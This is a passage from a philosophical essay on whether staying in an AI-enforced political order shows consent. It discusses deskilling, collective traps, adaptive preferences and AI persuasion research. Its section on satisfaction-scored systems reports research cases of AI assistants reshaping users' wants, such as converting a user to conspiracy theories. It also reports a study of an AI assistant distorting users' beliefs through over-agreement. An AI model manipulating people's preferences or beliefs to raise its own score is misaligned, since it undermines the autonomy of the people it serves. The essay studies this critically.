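People who have come to rely heavily on an order may stay even if someone pays all their moving costs. Suppose a woman always values her life in the order (*V*) at 50 points. At first she values life outside it (*W*) at 65, and her moving costs (*C*) are 10. She would gain by leaving, but she wants her son to finish school first. While she waits, AI does more and more of her work, her contacts abroad retire, and *W* falls by 2 points a year.

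| Year | *W* | *W* − *C* | Better off leaving? | Better off leaving if moving were free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 59 | 49 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 49 | 39 | No | No |

In year 3 she stays in the order because of the cost of moving. If someone offered to pay it, she would leave, which would show that she would rather live elsewhere. By year 8 she would turn down the same offer. She now prefers to stay, even though life in the order has not improved.

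Dependence can grow with every year a person stays and with every neighbour who also relies on the order, while the fare to leave stays the same. Dependence also affects people who want to replace the order rather than leave it. If nobody remembers how to run a court without AI, any new government will govern worse than it once could have.

### Skills that fade

People who hand a task to an AI system practise it less. Their skill may decline, and younger people may never acquire it. Jobs abroad that require the skill then become harder to get or keep.

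The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

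These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so losing skill that quickly would be striking. But they examined different patients in the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, though the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

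A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of them got worse and three got better. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained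 without it, but they studied only six doctors.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people a chatbot to help with fractions during a session of about 15 minutes, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. In their second experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of those problems, against 77 per cent for people who never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how to use the chatbot, although the groups had done about equally well on a test at the start.

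Other experiments suggest that much depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen AI help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items right per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not chosen it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that withhold the answer can prevent such losses but haven't yet made people better than those who practised without AI.

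Older technologies have had mixed effects. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but get worse at diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. Calculators improved pupils' problem-solving in two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies.

Years of living with AI could therefore plausibly leave people much less able to manage without it, but this is far from established. Even a large loss of skill would lower *W* only if life outside required the skill. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided could still work in the next country if clinics there use the same AI.

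### Work and institutions that disappear

A person can often relearn a skill, but it is harder if the school that taught it has closed. Suppose an order's AI settles land disputes free of charge and faster than any lawyer could. Clients choose the better service and stop hiring lawyers, young people stop studying law, and the law school shuts, though nobody planned this. Twenty years later, a woman who would once have trained as a lawyer and practised abroad has no profession to take with her if she leaves. A town that wants to govern itself can't find anyone to run a court.

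"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a process like this could affect a whole civilisation. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument, AI first replaces human workers and then the people who make economic decisions. Governments also come to rely on AI, and become effective but closed to democratic participation. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed their work, and they lose that reason when AI can do the work. Even if no AI system ever tried to seize power, institutions could slowly stop serving people, and people might be unable to reverse this.

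*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would lose their wages but not all their income. They would still own capital, AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, a few people becoming extremely powerful is a likelier danger than everybody losing power. The reply adds that AI systems with the right aims might make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans, and that people will have time to respond to a gradual problem as it emerges.

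The point about ownership is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it gives ordinary residents little reassurance. A shareholder can collect dividends abroad, but someone who lives on a monthly payment from the order may lose it if she leaves. If a few people own nearly everything, most residents will depend on such payments.

People also need a way to respond to the problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* answers that a corporation's AI systems can easily share information and plans, while AIs representing millions of people with different goals may struggle to act together.

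Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. English textile workers rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects "AI-loyalists" to defend AI against such resistance because their livelihoods depend on it. Resistance might well prevent an AI-enforced order from arising, but only if it came before residents lost the ability to resist. After that, an observer who counted departures couldn't tell the loyalist from the unemployed lawyer, since both would have stayed.

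### Staying because everyone else does

A woman who keeps all her skills may still find life outside worse because everyone she knows is inside. The twelve families in the earlier village example stayed for this reason. Each would have left if the others had come too. There is evidence of a stranger case on social media, where people keep using a product they would pay to get rid of.

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students in 2023 how much money they would want for deactivating their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. They then asked each student what it would be worth to them if every participating student at their university, themselves included, had to deactivate. The students knew that the researchers might act on their answers. The table gives averages for active users.

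| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| To quit when the researchers have offered the others money to quit too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| For everyone to quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Taken at face value, the TikTok answers mean that the average user is $24 worse off than if nobody at her university used the app. If she alone quit, she would be $79 worse off than if nobody used it, so she would want $55 to quit alone. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

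People can go on using something without wanting it to exist. About nine in ten TikTok users wanted money to quit alone, which by itself would suggest that nearly all of them valued it. But most of the same users would have paid to shut it down across their university. Map app users who were asked the same questions wanted the apps to continue, on average, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the result.

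The exact figures are less certain. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and the mass deactivation never happened because the researchers didn't recruit enough students. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes.

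The village families only need a way to leave together, because none would want to live in an empty village. TikTok users would still want $39 to quit after the researchers had made everyone else an offer. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by holding out whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if nobody held out. Group departures might therefore not free residents who each gain by using an order's digital identity system but would all prefer that nobody used it.

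Bursztyn and colleagues don't discuss governments, and their experiment can't show that the people of any state are in such a trap. Students can easily picture a university without TikTok for four weeks, but residents asked to picture their country without its present government might imagine a better government or a civil war, and their answers would depend on which. A government may also be more like a map app than like TikTok, in that residents would be sorry to lose the order even if everyone else lost it too. If so, they aren't in this kind of trap, however much each relies on the others to stay.

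An observer could ask residents what it would take for them to leave on their own, and then whether they would like a specific alternative to replace the order for everyone. The exit rate is evidence only about the first question.

### Taking an AI system's memory abroad

An order could reduce dependence by letting people take more with them when they leave. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, proposes this for customers of AI companies. An AI system becomes more useful to its users over months of conversations and corrections, but they can't transfer that history to a rival company. Stanger thinks they should be able to, just as they can keep their phone numbers when they change carrier. Stanger argues that if they can't, other protections are only principles of good governance, because a person who can't leave is a subject rather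 than a citizen.

The same idea would help someone emigrate from an AI-enforced order. If the woman in the first example could take along an assistant that knew her medical history and how she worked, she would need her lost skills less, and *W* would fall more slowly. She still couldn't take the law school or her friends. A phone number stays useful after someone switches carriers partly because customers of the old carrier can still call it. Stanger also wants different AI systems to connect through open protocols, which might help emigrants keep in touch and do business with people at home.

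Stanger's claim about citizens and subjects is too simple as a definition. A tourist can leave but isn't a citizen, and a voter who can't afford to emigrate isn't merely a subject, since she can help remove the government. Locke held nearly the reverse of Stanger's view, giving the right to leave only to people who weren't full members. Stanger's claim is more convincing as a point about power, since a ruler has less reason to treat people well when they have nowhere else to go.

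### Whether dependence rules out consent

People can consent to an order they depend on, even when relying on it has made life outside it worse. After three generations in a city, a family has forgotten how to farm and would go hungry if the shops closed. They may still think their grandparents were right to move there, and nobody thinks their inability to grow wheat invalidates their agreements with the grocer.

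Dependence makes staying poor evidence of consent. Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard asleep, can't leave the ship in mid-ocean, and neither can a sailor who signed on in port. The sailor has agreed to obey the master, but we know this from his signature, not from his presence on the ship. If the master now halves the sailor's wages, his staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the cut.

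Residents who voted for AI courts while they still had lawyers may well have consented to them. But if the order gives those courts wider powers twenty years later, when no lawyers are left, the residents' staying is very weak evidence that they accept the change.

We can learn more by asking a resident whether she would choose to rely on the order again, knowing how things turned out. The city family might say yes, but the woman in the first example might say no even in year 8, when she sincerely prefers to stay. Her answer would be less useful if the order had shaped her beliefs about what she had lost.

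### Causes, warnings and ways back

As with exit costs, an order bears more responsibility if it caused the dependence. If it closed the law school to stop lawyers from emigrating, it is like Klosko's hospital that infected its own patient. If the dependence arose only because clients preferred the AI, the order may not have wronged anyone.

Some cases are less clear. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can gain by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so draws attention to people who don't own one. An order might likewise keep a paper alternative to its digital services but let the queues for it grow to six hours.

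It also matters whether people knew what would happen. A doctor should warn a patient that a sleeping pill is habit-forming before the first dose, because it may be hard to stop later. An order that expected its help to erode people's skills would owe them a similar warning, because they might not notice the loss themselves. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help were not reliably better at it afterwards than people who had never had help, yet they rated their success more highly. Warning today's adults also doesn't help children born after the law school has closed, who never had the choice their parents made.

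Whether people can reverse their dependence probably matters most. If a resident could regain her independence with three months of practice and doesn't, that is some evidence that she is content to rely on the order. The Norwegian trial gives some hope that doctors, at least, can stop using AI without lasting harm to their skills. Institutions may be much harder to restore. Jedlička notes that societies often get locked into a technology because of money already spent, established routines and the difficulty of coordinating a change, rather than because it is the best available.

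Stanger suggests giving a community's AI system an expiry date, so that it continues only if the community votes to renew it. This works well if the community could manage without the system. A town that has renewed its AI court for thirty years and has no judges left will probably renew it again, however much people dislike it.

For such votes to mean much, the order would have to keep some human courts open and keep training people to run them, even if those courts were slower and more expensive. Residents might reasonably decide that this was a waste of money. If they voted to stop while they still had judges, and understood what they were giving up, their vote would be much better evidence of consent than their children's staying thirty years later.

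## Engineered contentment: when the order has shaped what people want

A resident who depends on the order may still wish she didn't. The order could remove that wish too, by shaping what she wants or believes. She would then say truthfully that she was content, and she would stay even if she would lose nothing by leaving.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He can't reach them, so he decides they are too green. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to raise a problem for utilitarians, who think we should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. Keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't seem to frustrate any want of his, since he thinks they are too green. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

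Elster calls the fox's attitude an adaptive preference, meaning a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has. Suppose a government closes its border, and twenty years later hardly anyone tells pollsters they want to travel abroad. If people lost interest because of the closure, the government can't defend the closure by citing the polls.

Fitting our wants to our options isn't always a mistake. La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain, and Elster's epigraph to his chapter is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what we cannot change. A dancer who ruins her knee and trains as a teacher has adjusted her wants, and most of us would admire her for it. Elster distinguishes this deliberate "character planning" from what happens to the fox, who doesn't notice that he has changed his mind. The dancer also still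 thinks dancing is wonderful. A resident who says Lisbon is lovely but she has made her peace with staying at home is like the dancer, while one who decided Lisbon was filthy the week Portugal refused her a visa is more like the fox.

Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes two objections to adaptive preferences. Elster's is that people don't hold them autonomously. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned that people can live very badly and still say they are satisfied. Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they can't get, so asking how happy they are makes their poverty look less serious than it is. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an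 account of well-being.

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, blames "habit, fear, low expectations, and unjust background conditions" for distorting people's choices and even their wishes for their own lives. She describes a group of Indian women who had taken part in a government consciousness-raising programme. When asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum thinks the programme had challenged entrenched satisfactions.

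Critics say the idea of adaptive preferences is insulting to the people it describes. An outsider, usually richer and better educated, tells a poor woman that she doesn't really want what she says she wants. The philosopher Serene Khader takes this charge seriously in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), and argues that people with such preferences often choose competently. A woman who always eats last, for example, may want more food as much as anyone, but need to keep the goodwill of a husband she depends on. Khader thinks outsiders should ask whether people can flourish with such preferences and whether they would revise them under better conditions, rather than whether those people are autonomous.

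The charge also applies to some critics of a contented order. If these critics call residents oppressed for complaining and brainwashed for not complaining, no order could satisfy them. But a critic can doubt that a woman's contentment shows consent without overruling her. The critic rejects only the government's inference that it may rule her because she wants to stay. Nobody should make her leave for her own good, even if the order did shape that wish.

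### Whose want is it?

One way to decide whether a want is a person's own is to look at how it arose, but this test excludes too much. If a want is hers only when nobody else shaped it, she has hardly any, since parents and teachers shape almost everything people care about. A weaker version excludes only wants that people formed because they had no alternative, as the fox did. That would still exclude the love of climbing that a girl may develop because there is nothing else to do in the remote valley where she grows up, though by the time she is forty it is surely her own.

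We could instead exclude wants that somebody instilled for their own benefit. This would rule out wants created by propaganda, but also a son's love of the family farm, if his parents encouraged it because they needed his help. The Indian women's new standards came from a government programme, so an observer who asked only who had shaped their wants might trust their old standards more.

Puryear's exception for extreme manipulation relies on another test, whether the person still responds to reasons. The farmer's son passes if he would give up the farm once it flooded every spring. This test is too strict about love, since a mother doesn't transfer her affection from her son to a nicer boy she meets. It is also too lenient when someone controls which reasons people hear. Suppose an order's assistant truthfully tells a resident about every murder in Lisbon but none of its concerts. She may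 weigh what she hears sensibly and still reach the conclusion the assistant's designers chose for her.

A third test is whether she would endorse the want on learning how it arose. This works well for the fox. If he realised he had called the grapes green only because they were out of reach, he would probably stop believing it. The farmer's son might learn why he loves the farm and go on loving it.

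The endorsement test fails when the same process has shaped both the want and the person's judgement of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses the way the assistant influenced her, though this outcome would once have horrified her.

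Asking Alice as she used to be would avoid this problem, but earlier selves are poor judges of growing up. A nine-year-old boy may dislike the thought of ever enjoying opera or kissing. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting the system change a person only if every version of her that it could produce would think the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This would protect Alice, but people's earlier and later selves often disagree, and then the system may have to do nothing to satisfy the rule. The rule is also hard to apply to a resident whom the order has taught since infancy, because she has no earlier self that it didn't shape.

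### Order C

Orders A and B had the same exit rate, although most residents of A preferred living there and most residents of B wanted to leave but faced a high exit cost. A third order, C, began with residents like B's, whose average gain from leaving was +10. Its government kept the border closed for ten years while its schools, news services and AI assistants shaped what residents wanted. The average gain is now −20, and the government has opened the border and cut the exit cost to 3.

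| | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from leaving, by residents' original wants | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Average gain from leaving, by their present wants | −20 | +10 | −20 |
| Exit cost | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| Share who leave | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Share who would leave if leaving were free | 2% | 84% | 2% |
| Share who would leave at an exit cost of 3 if they had their original wants | 1.1% | 76% | 76% |

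Making it easy to leave exposes B, because the residents who already want to go then leave. It doesn't expose C, where hardly anyone still wants to go. C's residents now want what A's residents want, so the two orders will have the same exit rate however easy or hard it is to leave. C would even pass the experiment suggested earlier, in which an order offers 10,000 randomly chosen residents a free move and a home abroad, because about 200 would settle there from either A or C.

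A and C have different histories, but a change in what residents want doesn't prove that anyone engineered it. C's residents might have changed their minds because the government repaired the hospitals, or because wages abroad collapsed. When any country improves, we would expect its people to have less to gain by leaving. To know whether C engineered its residents' contentment, we have to know what changed their minds.

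The figure of +10 doesn't describe anything for residents born after the change, because they never had other wants. There are countless other upbringings we could compare theirs with, and none is neutral. Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing. That baseline makes sense for an app that recommends videos, but for an order that runs the schools, doing nothing would mean closing them.

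### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, let their young people try another life before deciding whether to join the church. *Rumspringa*, literally "running around", is the period of adolescence that starts at 16 (Amish America, *Rumspringa & Amish Youth (Myths & Realities)*). Mazie (2005) writes in *Consenting Adults?* that the church releases young people from its rules for a year or more so they can try cars, alcohol and rock and roll.

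Most of them then join. Erraticus' *How to Keep Jews Jewish by Being More Like the Amish* (2016), a magazine article rather than a study, puts the share above 80 per cent, and above 90 per cent in some communities.

Joining the Amish church is better evidence of consent than ordinary residence, because members join by an adult vow, which is express consent. Paraphrasing Locke, Mazie writes that an Amish youth is born a member of no church. The young people know what the church is asking and how to refuse, as Simmons requires, and a substantial minority do refuse.

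The difficulty of leaving doesn't easily explain, on its own, why so many join. Amish communities shun people who leave, but mainly members who have broken their vow. A girl who never joins can usually go on seeing her family, so leaving is easiest at the age when she has to decide. It is still hard, because Amish children usually finish school at about 14 and she never acquired the skills that most outside jobs require. People who rely on AI might instead lose skills they once had.

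Her upbringing has also shaped what she would want from life outside. She has spent 16 years learning that family and church matter most and that the wider world is dangerous to her soul. In a few months she can find out whether she likes cars and beer, but she learns little about what it would be like to be a nurse in Chicago with savings and friends of her own.

A 2010 Econlib post argues that Amish women consent meaningfully despite their upbringing and are just as free as other American women. An Amish girl who marries an Amish boy, it argues, "knows what she's getting into". This is a fair challenge, because girls in secular suburbs also spend 16 years learning what to want, and very few of them become Amish. If upbringing cancelled the Amish girl's consent, it would be hard to explain why it didn't cancel theirs.

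The post also asks whether it would matter if 90 per cent of people were Amish. I think it would. A young woman who leaves the Amish now finds a large society nearby that offers work and includes others who have left. If nearly everyone were Amish, she would have far fewer places to go, and she might never meet anyone who lived differently.

Mazie thinks both sides in the philosophical debate about such groups are wrong. Liberals who would tolerate illiberal groups as long as members can leave greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires. Those who would reform the groups so that members can choose autonomously don't appreciate how much the state would have to intervene. To give an Amish girl a full sense of life outside, for example, the state might have to send her to an ordinary high school for four years, and her upbringing would then no longer be Amish. Mazie concludes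 that the right to leave is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a group.

*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* proposes more modest help for adults. The state would protect a narrow right to leave and add "entrance paths" into general society, which might include a free course for a 25-year-old who left school at 14. This interferes less with families than the Archipelago's compulsory class for children, but it helps only people who already want to leave, so hardly anyone in Order C would enrol.

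A period of choice may even make people more loyal. Erraticus quotes a claim from a book about rumspringa that no bond is firmer than one people choose freely after sampling the alternatives. If that is right, a ruler might offer each subject a short trial of life abroad, at an age and on terms he chose, to strengthen their loyalty.

### What conversations with AI can change

Order C moved the average gain by 30 units, or three standard deviations, to make B's residents like A's. Experiments with AI have found much smaller changes, but they usually involve only one short conversation.

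In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to win them over to a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People moved 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when researchers told the models simply to be persuasive, and 10.6 points when they told the models to use facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

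Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

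These results complicate the test of responding to reasons, because information seems to have persuaded people, but false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Whether people felt that a partner had lied also had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A resident could respond to reasons in the ordinary way and still believe whatever the order's assistant told her.

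People in such experiments often know what the AI is trying to do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation shifted support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI can also change people's attitudes without openly trying to persuade them. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) report in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that most people in this research didn't notice the influence, and that warning them didn't help.

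Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied moral judgements rather than political opinions. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, yet people found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The study is small. Very high or low ratings also tend to drift back towards the middle anyway, though Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

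Rahman and colleagues asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. Compared with people who only read a fixed AI-written text, those who talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to concern for others and for tradition. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations.

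A month of conversations with an AI can also change whom people want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They asked participants before and after whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The share choosing a human fell by about ten points among participants assigned personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

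It isn't clear that anything went wrong in the experiment with ChatGPT. In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who chatted with an AI about their feelings found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may have learned something true. They may also have grown used to the AI's ready sympathy. If residents came to prefer an order's AI in this way, the order's defenders could fairly say that residents had tried it and liked it.

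Most of the persuasion effects that researchers followed for long enough had faded.

| Study | Measure | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Effect of one AI model on political attitudes | Full effect | 36–42% of it after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Effect of AI on political attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality rating when the chatbot argued for leniency (9-point scale) | From 7.5 to 7.0 | 6.8 after two weeks |
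| Rahman and colleagues | Weight on personal interests | 0.37–0.51 standard deviations | Near zero by the next task |

An order whose assistants talk to residents every day would not need the effect of any one conversation to last. If many residents were undecided, it would not need to move them by three standard deviations either. Suppose the average gain from leaving is 0 and the exit cost is 3, so 38 per cent leave. If the order lowers the average gain by half a standard deviation, only 21 per cent leave. Half a standard deviation is about the largest shift Rahman and colleagues found, although they measured people's values, not their wish to emigrate.

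The fading also suggests a way to detect some orders like C. If residents' contentment depends on constant conversation with the order's assistants, it should weaken when they spend time away from them. An observer could send a random group abroad for a year and then ask whether they wanted to go home. But living abroad also changes what people want, and wants formed in childhood may not fade at all.

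### Systems scored by satisfaction

An order could shape its residents' wants without anyone planning it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues used simple invented cases to explain how a system trained to maximise the satisfaction people feel at each moment can score well either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want.

In one of these cases, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. If the system plans one step ahead, it will leave him alone, but if it plans three steps ahead, it will convert him, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it would get by doing nothing.

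Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person would give it a higher average score than the original person ever could.

The result matters more for an AI-enforced order than for an app because governments plan over long periods. Suppose a re-education campaign would lower residents' satisfaction by 10 points in its first year and raise it by half a point in every later year. A system planning five years ahead would reject the campaign, but one planning fifty years ahead would adopt it, because the gains would exceed the loss from the 22nd year. If the order's rulers scored the system on how few people left, it would have a similar reason to change residents' wants whenever that was easier than improving their lives.

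Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that developers might give such a system. Each either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be much use.

Later evidence from real conversations supports part of this concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, used AI to identify conversations with its assistant, Claude, that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually Claude had agreed too readily with something the user already believed. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

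Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Ratings may therefore reflect the harms people recognise but not those that have changed their minds.

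These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The study also doesn't show that training on approval must make a system worse. Sharma and colleagues selected Claude's answers using scores from a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and this did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

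### Contentment that people pretend

Residents may also say they are content because they are afraid to say anything else, as the subjects of Hume's usurper probably would have if surveyed.

Political scientists use list experiments to get more honest answers. They divide people at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a fourth statement added, "I support the government." If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.5, about 60 per cent of people support the government, although the researchers can't tell which ones. If 90 per cent say they support it when asked directly, about 30 per cent seem to be pretending.

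In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin. They put it at about 80 per cent, within ten points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that most of it was genuine. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found a much larger gap. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent.

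With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the method has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. People also tend to undercount on longer lists, which makes support look lower than it is. Frye and colleagues found signs of this when they added a harmless fourth statement.

List experiments also depend on people believing that nobody can work out their individual answers. If an AI-enforced order keeps records on everyone, those records may show which of the harmless statements are true of a woman, such as whether she owns a bicycle. Subtracting those from her total could reveal what she thinks of the government. If she realised this, she would answer as carefully as if she had been asked directly.

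Even a perfect list experiment would not distinguish Order C from Order A, because it can detect when frightened people are pretending, but C's residents would be telling the truth.
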